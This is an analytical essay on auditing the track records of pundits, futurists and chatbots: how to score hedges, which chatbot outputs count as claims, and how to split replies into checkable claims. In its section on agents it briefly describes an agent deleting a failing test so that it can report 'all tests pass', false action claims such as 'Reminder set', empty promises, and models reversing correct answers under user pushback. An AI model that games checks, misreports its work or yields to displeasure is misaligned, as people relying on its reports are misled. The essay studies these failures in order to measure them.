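| Kathleen Parker | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6.7 | 10.0 (1st) |
| Nancy Pelosi | 20 | 3 | 4 | 6.3 | 7.4 (6th) |
| David Brooks | 13 | 2 | 4 | 5.8 | 7.3 (7th) |
| Eugene Robinson | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 7.5 (5th) |
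| Hank Paulson | 16 | 4 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.0 (9th) |

Parker, a columnist, rises from fifth to first. Senator Schumer never hedged, so his score stays the same, but he falls from fourth to eighth as others overtake him. It would be rash to conclude that Parker was the best forecaster. She made only four firm predictions, and a coin would call four out of four correctly one time in sixteen. (The counts also contain slips. Brooks's profile mentions 29 predictions, while the box beside it lists 19.)

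The same choice affects the study's main conclusion, that pundits as a group do no better than a coin flip. The published counts for all 26 people total 229 right, 130 wrong and 77 hedged. The hit rate is 53% (229/436) if hedges count as failures and 64% (229/359) if they are excluded. Donaldson and colleagues list the columnist George Will as significantly worse than a coin flip, although he was right 18 times and wrong 14 times. He also hedged 16 times, and their significance test treats every hedge as a failure.

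Will's accuracy can be calculated with or without his 16 hedges. A reader deciding whether his column is worth her time might reasonably count them against him, since they told her little. But hedges are not errors, and someone deciding whether to believe his firm predictions should exclude them and separately report his coverage, the share of cases in which he committed himself. Will's coverage was 32 out of 48, or 67%, and Krugman's was 94%.

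Repetition and doubtful sincerity in the data would trouble an auditor more than the hedges. Senator Lindsey Graham, an ally of the Republican candidate John McCain, got 27 of 41 predictions wrong, partly because he kept finding new ways to say that McCain would win. A single mistaken belief can count against a talkative speaker many times. Donaldson and colleagues remark that Governor Rendell seemed to be reciting his party's rhetoric "rather than making genuine personal predictions", but they scored him like everyone else, and his predictions mostly came true because his party won. A campaign spokesman who says on television that his candidate will win is repeating a script more than he is forecasting, even though part of the audience takes him at his word.

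### Ray Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

The futurist Ray Kurzweil has published predictions about technology since the 1980s. By his own count, 127 of 147 (86%) were correct. Other graders have given him much lower scores.

For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) recruited volunteers through the online forum LessWrong to grade 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They used a five-point scale of true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. 42% of their verdicts were true or weakly true, and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, graded more harshly, with 30% of verdicts true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%.

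| Grader | Predictions | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | Correct, or "essentially correct" | 86% |
| LessWrong volunteers | 172 from one book | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Luu | 59 from Wikipedia | True as written | 7% |
| Luu, with borderline items | 62 from Wikipedia | True as written | 11% |

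Part of the disagreement comes from the lists. The LessWrong predictions all looked ten years ahead, while Wikipedia's list ranged more widely and included some that looked twenty years ahead. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu described the 7% as the result for "the exact predictions" behind the 86%, which overstates the match. An admirer of Kurzweil had cited the Wikipedia list in support of the 86%, but Kurzweil's figure covers 147 predictions and Luu rated about 60. In 2022 Luu was more careful and wrote that a survey of all Kurzweil's predictions would probably change the 7% somewhat, though not to anything like 86%.

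Partial credit accounts for more of it. Kurzweil's 127 successes include 12 that were off by a year or two, and counting those builds Tetlock's timing excuse into the score. Without them he would have 115 of 147, or 78%. Luu's review contains a cleaner test, because it grades nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004 by two rules. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 for what he wrote, but between 7 and 8 if being right about the general direction is enough. The looser rule raises Yegge's score from 50% to between 78% and 89%, with the same predictions and the same grader.

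Some predictions are worded so that even a strict grader has to choose between readings. Kurzweil predicted that robotic leg prostheses would allow paraplegic people to walk. Luu marked this false because at most a few prototypes existed, but a grader who took it to mean that such devices exist somewhere could mark it true. One commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that a statement of the form "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once.

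Compound predictions are even harder to score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treated these as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore gets one out of two if the parts count separately, but no credit if every part has to hold.

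Commenters disagreed about which was right. One argued that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so each should be scored separately, whereas "A, because B" makes A depend on B. Another replied that the remark about local roads spelled out what the first sentence already implied. The second view seems better in this case, because readers told that intelligent roads were mainly for long journeys would not have expected them on every street, so the extra point credits Kurzweil twice for the same claim.

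Graders can also be inconsistent about when they split a group of statements into separate predictions. Another commenter imagined a group of four statements in which the last three depend on the first. If all four come true, a friendly grader can count four successes, but if the first fails and the others therefore fail too, he may be tempted to count only one failure. Given one group that succeeds and one that fails, counting every statement separately gives 4 out of 8, or 50%, while the friendly grader's method gives 4 out of 5, or 80%.

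A prediction can also be compound because it includes a reason. Luu notes that futurists often predicted that something would happen through a particular mechanism, and were right about the event but wrong about the mechanism. Those predictions were false if read strictly, but Luu, the harshest of these graders, still gave credit for them.

None of this brings the score up to 86%. The two groups of volunteers gave credit for weakly true predictions and still scored Kurzweil at 42% and 30%. Both groups used the same list and scale, so the 12-point difference came from who was judging.

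### Casual predictions and difficult ones

Luu's review started a dispute with Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score three mid-twentieth-century science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for having been right.

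Arb collected 475 files of the writers' essays, books and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction. It left out fiction, which is right for a record of committed claims, because a novelist doesn't claim that her plot will happen. Arb searched the files for predictions by pattern-matching and by hand, though others have since used a language model for this step. It then paid contractors to score the predictions. Where a prediction had no date, Arb usually assumed the average time horizon of that author's dated predictions. The contractors also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to suggest it).

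Karnofsky did not ask Arb to judge how confident the writers had been. He was more interested in whether they made surprising predictions that came true than in whether they knew their own limits. His hit rates leave out predictions that Arb classed as ambiguous or near misses. The last column of this table is not from Karnofsky and counts all of those predictions as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the third group is wrong |
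|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The writers' records differ more on difficult predictions. On those rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov had 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke had 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein had one right and 16 wrong. Many of Heinlein's successes overall were safe statements, such as that there would be no time travel. Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), concludes that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

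In hindsight, it is hard to judge how difficult a prediction was. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, "though a manned expedition will be in the works". Karnofsky thought this impressive. Leech recalls often smirking at a claim, then realizing that it had come true under a different name. A grader who doesn't recognize an old description of a familiar technology will mark a correct prediction as wrong.

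Still, a hit rate is weak evidence of skill unless it accounts for how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets. Luu points out that Caplan mostly waits for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then bets against it. This is a sensible way to bet, but it doesn't show how he would do on questions he didn't choose.

Karnofsky argues that we should read casual predictions differently from careful ones. The three writers gave no probabilities and little reasoning, and he thinks they were mostly guessing off the cuff. He contrasts them with recent forecasters of "transformative AI" (systems powerful enough to reshape society), who spent thousands of hours weighing evidence and trained themselves to state probabilities. If off-the-cuff guesses come true almost half the time, he reasons, careful forecasts deserve to be taken seriously.

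Karnofsky also separates being wrong from being overconfident. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a well-known work of professional futurism, got about 45% of its forecasts right. Luke Muehlhauser, Karnofsky's colleague, judged Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he read their forecasts as 90–95% certain. Karnofsky thinks 45% is respectable for interesting predictions, whatever their tone. The book's Brier score depends on the probability imputed to its forecasts. If each forecast meant 90%, the score is about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by saying 50% every time. If each meant 45%, the score is slightly better than 0.25.

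Luu objects to almost every step. Near misses are misses, Luu argues, so leaving them out of the denominator inflates the writers' hit rates. Some of the predictions that Arb marked "unambiguously right" were also too vague to be wrong. One was a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and another said only that something "may well" happen. Luu had refused to score Michio Kaku's "may" statements because such statements are true whether or not the event occurs. Luu adds that these hit rates can't be compared with those of precise forecasts, and that attaching a probability to a guess doesn't make it careful.

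The objection about near misses is correct, but even if every item in the table's third group was a near miss, Asimov would lose only nine percentage points and Clarke seven. The vague items may matter more. Luu accepts that after a correction for near misses, all three writers still do significantly better than the futurists in Luu's own review. Karnofsky's inference from casual predictions to careful ones remains in dispute, and no way of scoring the three writers can settle it. His decision to ignore confidence suits his question of whether anyone can predict that far ahead, but it would not suit an audit of how far to trust a speaker who sounds certain.

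Luu and Karnofsky also differ over how to combine graders. In 2020 Armstrong repeated his exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Karnofsky pooled all the verdicts, of which 12% were "true" and 52% "false". Luu first averaged the verdicts on each prediction, and found that 3 of the 105 (3%) rounded to "true" and 32 (30%) to "false". Luu's method is sounder in one way, because volunteers skipped some predictions and pooling gives more weight to the predictions that more people graded. But averaging also makes both extremes rarer, since a few dissenting verdicts can pull a prediction toward the middle.

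### Predictions that cannot fail

Luu's 2026 review of predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, is useful because Luu explains which statements to leave out. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, then read the linked posts and discarded some predictions that ChatGPT had misread. Luu also removed statements that were unfalsifiable or bound to be true.

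One of the excluded predictions was Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user had scored it as a failed prediction of collapse, which was unfair because OpenAI did raise the money. Luu didn't count it as a success either. A company that spends more than it earns has to find money or close, so the prediction was close to a tautology.

Statements that could hardly be false can hide failed predictions in an average score. Suppose a pundit makes ten bold predictions with near-total certainty and all of them fail. His Brier score is about 1, the worst possible. If he adds 990 of these safe statements with equal certainty, his score falls to about 0.01, although nobody has more reason to believe his next bold prediction.

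Excluding the OpenAI prediction, though, removed a statement that would have counted in Zitron's favor. The prediction was nearly certain only if one assumed that the company would keep losing money, which was itself a forecast, although an easy one. Arb's approach seems safer. A grader can keep an easy prediction, mark it as easy, and report results with and without it, so that readers don't have to trust her sense of what was obvious.

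Luu takes rhetorical certainty at face value. Zitron called Google's target for users of its Gemini chatbot "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and Luu says that some of Zitron's wording deserves a rating of "six 9s", or 99.9999%. Zitron was certainly committed to the view that Google would miss the target, but people exaggerate when they are angry, and few readers would take the insult as a probability. The choice between 99% and 99.9999% hardly affects a Brier score, because the penalty for a false claim is 0.98 at the lower figure and 1.00 at the higher. Reading the outburst as 80% makes more difference, since the penalty falls to 0.64.

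Some of Zitron's readers have defended him by saying that Luu's review ignored his other arguments. Others deny that he made the predictions at all, or use the timing excuse, saying that he is early and not wrong. Luu quotes a comment by Zitron, which was not a reply to the review, in which he describes his work as thorough and says that he has thought through every point. One reader found that Luu had taken a prediction to be about OpenAI's GPT-5 model when it was probably about GPT-4.5. Luu corrected the review and added that the original wording was unclear. Luu expects that other errors remain, and suggests that scoring the predictions well would take either a grader of unusual endurance or a team of people scoring independently.

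## Deciding which model outputs enter the audit

Arb could leave out Asimov's novels and score his essays and interviews. A chatbot's log is harder to sort, because one conversation may contain a factual answer, a short story, a list of ideas and a promise to check back tomorrow. An auditor has to work out which of these were presented as true.

### Sincere and performative assertion

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. The norms don't cover performative assertions, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. These include brainstorming, arguing a side, persuasive writing, role-play that the user has set up, and answers within a framework that is clear from context, such as explaining what a religious teaching means to believers.

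OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, reaches much the same conclusion based on what the user expects. In one example, a user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the model supplies an unemployment rate of 2.3%. OpenAI comments in the October 2025 edition, "It's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth." OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision that clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

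Both tests depend on the user knowing that the model is performing, and sometimes she doesn't. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and it answers "No". OpenAI accepts this reply but notes that the user may not know about the instruction. If she doesn't, she has no sign that the answer is a performance. An auditor who wants to know what users were told should therefore count factual claims made under a hidden persona, and use the honesty tests to judge whether anyone lied.

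An auditor can use the distinction without assuming that any model follows it. Neither document is evidence of what models do, and OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Direct answers and writing on request

A direct answer to a factual question is the clearest case of an output that should count, and OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty supports counting it. OpenAI wants models to signal uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", by default with everyday phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages. It ranks a confident right answer highest and a confident wrong answer lowest, and ranks giving no answer above a hedged wrong one. If a company trains its model to follow that policy, an answer without a hedge implies that no warning was needed, so the auditor can fairly treat it as a confident claim.

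The same goes for precise numbers. One of OpenAI's examples asks how many species of megafauna (very large animals) went extinct in the last ice age. OpenAI approves "over 100" and "100-150" but rejects "127", because the model is unsure. If the true number were 130, the range would be right, and an auditor who also accepted "127" as close enough would be rewarding false precision.

A direct answer that accepts a false premise in the question should count, with a label that separates it from answers to neutral questions. Suppose a user asks why Ada Whitlock resigned from the Kellbrook Bridge project, and the chatbot gives a reason although she never worked on it. Although the user introduced the falsehood, which is an argument for leniency, the chatbot presupposed it and added a detail of its own, giving the user more reason to believe it.

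Fiction is mostly easy to exclude. A ghost story set on a bridge is not a claim that the bridge is haunted. The exception is a fact the user asked the model to get right. A novelist who requests a scene that includes the bridge's correct opening date will rely on that date as much as if she had asked for it alone, so an audit of reliance should count it.

When a user asks for a persuasive essay arguing that cities should limit buildings to three stories, the thesis belongs to the user, and auditors should not score it as the model's opinion. An audit of reliance should ignore the thesis and the choice of emphasis but count the checkable facts, because the user may well publish them and a made-up statistic in an essay can mislead her as badly as one in a direct answer. The argument for excluding these facts is that she asked for a one-sided piece, but that request doesn't permit the model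 to make facts up. Whether an invented fact is also a lie depends on the definition used in the honesty test.

Remarks that frame a performance can be sincere. OpenAI's sample answer to a request for an argument that Stalin was a good leader begins with the statement that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. That statement is separate from the requested argument, so it counts like any other direct statement.

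The auditor should judge brainstormed answers by what the user asked for. If a user asks "Who might have designed the bridge?", a list of five names that includes Whitlock offers possibilities and doesn't assert that she did it. But a user who says "Give me five books about the bridge" is asking for books that exist, so the chatbot makes two false claims if two of them don't. Any description attached to an idea, such as "Whitlock, who built three other bridges in the county", counts as a claim even if the idea does not.

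### Reasoning before the answer

Many models write out their working before they answer. OpenAI hides this text from users and developers, except perhaps in summary, partly because it may contain content that breaks the company's policies. Other products show more of it, and the argument for counting it is that a user who reads it may come to believe a false statement there.

The argument against scoring a model's working is that it includes ideas the model is only trying out, so scoring them penalizes the model for checking. Suppose a model considers and rejects 1931 and then 1933 as the bridge's opening date, and correctly answers 1932. Its hit rate is one in three if the auditor counts every date, but one in one if the auditor counts only the answer.

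OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its example of a hard mathematics problem. A reply that describes two failed approaches and then says it could not find a solution has "minor issues", whereas a confident wrong solution is a violation. A sensible rule is to exclude whatever the model abandons and include any step that the final answer relies on, provided the user could see it. For example, "The 1932 council minutes record the opening" is a claim if the answer relies on it, and if no such minutes exist, the claim is false even if the opening date is right.

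In an honesty audit, a model's reasoning is more useful as evidence than as a set of claims. If the model settles on 1932 in its reasoning but answers 1933, the mismatch matters more than either date. Under Anthropic's constitution, reasoning can be exploratory but should be continuous with the final response and reflect the model's true reasons. However, written reasoning may not show everything that produced an answer, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model lied.

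### One-word and rapid-fire answers

One-word answers are easy to score, but the format can change the answer. Röttger and colleagues showed this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), which examined the Political Compass Test, a popular way to measure the political views of language models. The test has 62 statements with fixed options from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and most earlier studies had forced models to choose an option. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. The answers also varied with the wording used to force a choice, and changed again when the models could reply at length. Those models are now old, but the criticism is about method. In *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger and another group of colleagues used requests for writing help, which are closer to what users send.

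Political opinions have no answer key, so those results don't show whether short answers are less accurate. Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, found evidence that they are in its 2025 Phare benchmark. Instructions to be concise made models more prone to factual errors, and in the worst cases their score for resisting such errors dropped by 20%. Giskard's explanation is that a model can accept a false premise in a few words but needs a few sentences to explain what is wrong with it.

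OpenAI's examples include two forced answers that an auditor could easily misread. In the first, a user says they will be punished unless the model picks a side in a debate, and the approved reply is "Oh no, I'm flipping an imaginary coin and landing on: YES". A program that searches replies for "yes" or "no" would record this as an opinion. In the second, the model is protecting a confidential instruction. It deflects a question about the text, and the user then demands a YES or NO. OpenAI approves "NO" and labels it a lie. The required format prevented the model from deflecting again.

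Whether a forced answer counts depends largely on who chose the format, since the format may allow no caveat but the user still relies on the answer. A user who asks for one word has knowingly given up caveats and will act on the answer, so it belongs in the hit rate. The model can often express doubt even then, because "unknown" and "probably" are single words too. If the auditor imposed the format, the result describes the model under that format. The auditor should ask a sample of the same questions in open form before drawing conclusions about ordinary use.

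The auditor should not treat the missing caveat as a sign of confidence in either case. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, would give 60% confidence in each answer if asked, and gets 60 right. If she asks for the model's confidence and uses the 60%, the Brier score is 0.24. If she instead reads every bare "yes" or "no" as 99% certain, the score worsens to 0.39 entirely because of her assumption.

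### Agents' reports and promises

An agent is a model that can act, for example by running programs and editing files, and it usually reports on its work when it stops. "All tests pass" is a factual claim, and a programmer may rely on it when deciding to release software. The auditor can often check it more easily than a historical fact, because the log records which tests ran. If the agent ran 40 of 50 tests and all 40 passed, it had no basis for saying "all". If it deleted the one test that failed, the claim is literally true but implies that the code works, and an audit of reliance should score that implied claim as well.

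Promises are harder because they are about what the agent will do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) treats a promise as an obligation to the user to act once some condition holds, within a set time, unless something releases the agent from it. The commitment is empty if nothing in the agent's tools or the way it is run would let it keep the promise, as when a chatbot that runs only when the user writes says "I'll remind you tomorrow". The paper distinguishes empty commitments from false action claims, such as "Reminder set" when no reminder exists, and from promises that the agent could have kept with an available tool but never set up.

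Their rules for what doesn't count as a promise are useful to any auditor. The rules exclude offers ("want me to draft it?"), plans the agent carries out in the same turn, polite closings, and text written for the user to send. If a chatbot drafts an email that says "I'll deliver the report on Friday", the user is making the promise. The rules also exclude statements of ability, such as "I can set reminders". A track record shouldn't exclude these, because a statement of ability is a factual claim, and a false one should count.

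Tang and colleagues put 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", to four small open-weight models, which anyone can download. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of the replies failed. In 37.2% the model made an empty promise, and in 8.7% it reported an action that never happened. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, failed in 4.4% and made no false action claim in any of its 5,860 replies, though it also judged its own answers. The 45.9% is higher than an ordinary log would show, because just over half the requests came from hand-written templates. On requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, the failure rate was 26.2%.

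When the small models had a scheduling tool, they failed to use it for 16.4% of the promises that needed it. More than half of these failures were in replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time for a reminder. When Tang and colleagues stopped counting such replies as failures, the rate fell to 7.6%. That decision seems right, because a user who has just been asked for a time knows that nothing is arranged yet.

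Many of the empty promises look like mistakes. The failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0% when the models were told, in four sentences, that they ran only when the user wrote, could not act between messages, kept no memory and could contact nobody. Honesty auditors should therefore find out what the agent knew about its situation before they call an empty promise a lie.

Tang and colleagues judge a promise when the agent makes it, which lets a company catch empty promises before release. An auditor with a log can also wait until the promise falls due and check whether the agent kept it, which catches promises the agent could have kept but didn't. Promises need a separate score, because a user who wants to know whether to trust an agent's facts learns little from whether it keeps its promises.

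### Repeated and changing answers

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Each answer counts as a claim only if someone received it. If a hundred users ask who designed the bridge, and 70 are told "Ada Whitlock" and 30 are told another name, the chatbot has made a hundred claims. The 70/30 split is a fact about the model, but an auditor shouldn't treat it as a stated confidence of 70%, because each user was given a name with no mention of uncertainty.

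Counting every reply gives popular questions more weight. Suppose a log holds 100 replies to ten questions. The model answers one question 91 times, always wrongly, and answers each of the other nine once, correctly. Its hit rate is 9% per reply and 90% per question. The per-reply rate is right for an audit of how often users were misled, and the per-question rate is right for an audit of knowledge. The same problem arose with Senator Graham, where one mistaken belief about an election counted many times.

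Averages also hide how consistent a model is. For its o3-pro model in 2025, OpenAI reported a "4/4 reliability" test, in which a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all four attempts. A model with an independent 80% chance of being right on every attempt at every question has the same average hit rate as one that is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. On the four-attempt test, the first scores about 41% (0.8 multiplied by itself four times) and the second scores 80%. A user who asks only once faces the same risk of error with either model, but a user who can ask again and compare the answers is better off with the first, because its errors show up as disagreements.

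In an honesty test, repeated samples also show whether a model answers consistently enough to be credited with a belief. Ren and colleagues required this consistency, and a model that names Whitlock 55 times in 100 hardly has a belief on the question.

#### Reversals under pushback

When a model corrects itself within a single reply ("1931, or rather 1932"), only the corrected date counts, because the model withdraws the error before anyone can act on it. Reversals in later replies are harder to score. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but when the user responds to each answer with "Are you sure?", it abandons 20 of its right answers and corrects 10 of its wrong ones. It then scores 80 on its first answers and 70 on its final ones.

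| Answers counted | Right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Last only | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Both | 150 of 200 | 75% |

Under the retraction test, the last answer counts, because a speaker who withdraws a claim no longer has to defend it. But the user may have already acted on the first answer, and many users never ask a second time. Pooling the two answers is the least informative choice, because the resulting 75% describes neither the users who stopped after the first answer nor those who kept asking. The auditor should score the first and last answers separately and report how many changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

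She should also record what prompted the change. If the user produced a photograph of the plaque, the last answer is the better guide to what the model will keep claiming. If the user only sounded displeased, the reversal is itself a fault. OpenAI writes that a model "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". Giskard's tests suggest that tone matters even without pushback, since some models became up to 15% worse at correcting a false claim when the user stated it confidently.

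### Does a disclaimer cancel the claim?

Chatbot companies commonly post a notice that their product can make mistakes. If that notice meant that no output counted as a committed claim, coverage would be zero and there would be nothing to audit. Two rulings on this question seem at first to conflict.

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT made up a claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, in *Walters v. OpenAI*, and lost in May 2025. The court held that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have taken the output as stating actual facts, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

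The court had much more evidence than OpenAI's disclaimer, so Benesch, a law firm, reads the decision too broadly in treating it as resting on that disclaimer. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the document he linked and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had the real complaint, and found within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false. Walters had argued that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, so users expect facts from it, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. That argument is much stronger for a user who knows less than Riehl did.

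The court gave two other reasons, either of which would have defeated the claim. Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. According to Eric Goldman's blog, a case this weak offers only limited lessons, and this whole kind of lawsuit is moot if disclaimers are enough to prevent liability.

The other ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards, which Air Canada did not allow. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for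 everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Fodor's reports that he also noted that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, lists reliance and a resulting loss among the elements Moffatt proved. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that Moffatt received $650.88 in damages.

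The two results are compatible. Riehl had specific reasons to doubt the output and did not believe it, while Moffatt had no such warning and lost money. The legal questions also differed, since defamation depends on how a reader would understand the words, and negligent misrepresentation on whether someone relied on them. Neither ruling decides whether a general notice alone cancels a claim that a user believes.

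Later cases may decide whether people can be assumed to discount what chatbots tell them. Benesch notes that a plaintiff named Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over false accusations of sexual assault and false criminal records that its chatbot generated. As more people treat chatbots as an ordinary source of information, it becomes less plausible that they discount every answer.

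An auditor can decide how to treat disclaimers without waiting for the courts. Answers given under a general notice should count as committed claims, because the notice accompanies true and false answers alike and doesn't help the user tell them apart. A specific warning, such as "I can't open that link, but the complaint probably alleges fraud," tells the user which statement to doubt, and the auditor should treat it as a hedge on that statement alone.

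### What to count for each purpose

| Kind of output | Audit to guide reliance | Audit of knowledge | Audit of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Count | Count | Count, and compare with the model's belief |
| Fiction or role-play the user set up | Only facts the user asked to have right | Leave out | Leave out |
| Persuasive writing on request | Checkable facts, not the thesis | Leave out | Depends on the test's definition of a lie |
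| Brainstormed ideas | Only facts stated about them | Leave out | Leave out |
| Reasoning before the answer | Visible steps that the answer relies on | Final answer only | Use as evidence of belief |
| One-word answer | Count if the user chose the format | Count if one word can answer the question | Ask again in open form first |
| Agent's report on its work | Count, and check against the log | Leave out | Count, and compare with what the agent had seen |
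| Agent's promise | Count in a separate score | Leave out | Count if the agent had information showing it could not keep it |
| Regenerated answers | Every answer a user received | Average for each question | Use to establish a consistent belief |
| Answer reversed under pushback | First and last, scored separately | First answer to a neutral question | Both, with the reason for the change |
| Any answer under a general disclaimer | Count | Count | Count |

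## Splitting text into claims and checking that coders agree

An auditor usually can't score a direct answer as a whole, because some parts may be true and others false. She has to split it into claims that she can check one at a time. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Kellbrook is a lovely bridge. I think Ada Whitlock designed it in 1930, after training in Leeds. It opened two years later and could stand for another century."

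She first selects what she can check, so she drops the first sentence, which is an opinion, and the remark about another century, which is speculation. Next she replaces "it" with "Kellbrook Bridge" so that each claim makes sense on its own. Then she splits the remaining text into claims about the designer, the date of the design, Whitlock's training and the bridge's opening.

Automatic methods take similar steps, usually by prompting a language model, but not always in that order. The method in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) restores context before splitting, and rejects any sentence whose context it can't restore. *CREDENCE* (2026) splits first and then repairs the pieces, for example by turning "He received the Nobel Prize" into a claim about Albert Einstein.

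A claim extracted without enough context can be mistaken for a claim about someone else. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence that describes someone named Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. An extractor might shorten it to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then return a page about a John Miller who designs buildings, and the auditor would wrongly record the claim as supported.

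Their own method, Claimify, also checks for ambiguity. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, even in context, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear part. This avoids marking a chatbot wrong for a claim it didn't make, but it also leaves vague writing unscored. An auditor who adopts the rule should report how many sentences she discarded.

### How a guess becomes an assertion

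The Kellbrook reply contains a single "I think", which is easy to lose when the sentence is split.

| Words in the reply | Careless claim | Careful claim |
|---|---|---|
| "I think Ada Whitlock designed it" | Ada Whitlock designed Kellbrook Bridge. | I think Ada Whitlock designed Kellbrook Bridge. |
| "in 1930" | The design dates from 1930. | I think the design dates from 1930. |
| "after training in Leeds" | Ada Whitlock trained in Leeds. | Ada Whitlock trained in Leeds. (Check whether "I think" applies.) |
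| "It opened two years later" | Kellbrook Bridge opened in 1932. | I think Kellbrook Bridge opened in 1932. |

The opening date is the easiest to get wrong. The chatbot never mentioned 1932. That date is inferred from the guess of 1930, so it is no more certain than that guess.

Suppose somebody else designed the bridge and the other three claims are true. The careless list gives the chatbot a hit rate of 75% on four firm claims. The careful list contains one firm claim, which is true, and three hedged ones, two of which are true. The chatbot hedged the false claim, but the careless list doesn't show that.

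Some published prompts are designed to remove hedges. The extraction prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025), a study of how language models express uncertainty, turns "I think the answer is 3" into "The answer is 3". It also splits a statement that a television character appears in "either the first or second episode" into two claims, one for each episode. If she appears in only one of them, the original statement is true but one of the extracted claims is false.

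The auditor can safely remove the hedge if they record it separately. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) includes a prompt for a model to extract each assertion and score how decisive the answer was from its wording alone. Turning such wording into a probability is a separate problem.

The record also has to show which claim each hedge belongs to. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) uses a prompt to extract only the words that express doubt about one named medical finding at a time. The model extracted "or" most often, 373 times, compared with 239 for "likely". An auditor who searches only for words such as "probably" would miss the hedges that use "or".

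Hedges also disappear when software summarizes conversations. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products that store facts from chats for later use. They rewrote a hedged remark as a flat fact in all ten test cases, while a system that kept the original wording never did. An auditor should therefore work from the original log.

Claimify can make the opposite mistake and delete a claim along with its hedge. Given a sentence saying that human activities threaten some organisms, which "may not survive much longer" without conservation, it keeps the claim about the threats and drops the prediction. That makes sense for a fact-checker, who can't yet find out whether the organisms survived. But an auditor scoring a track record years later can, and the same rule would discard forecasts that have since come true or failed.

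### What the automatic methods count

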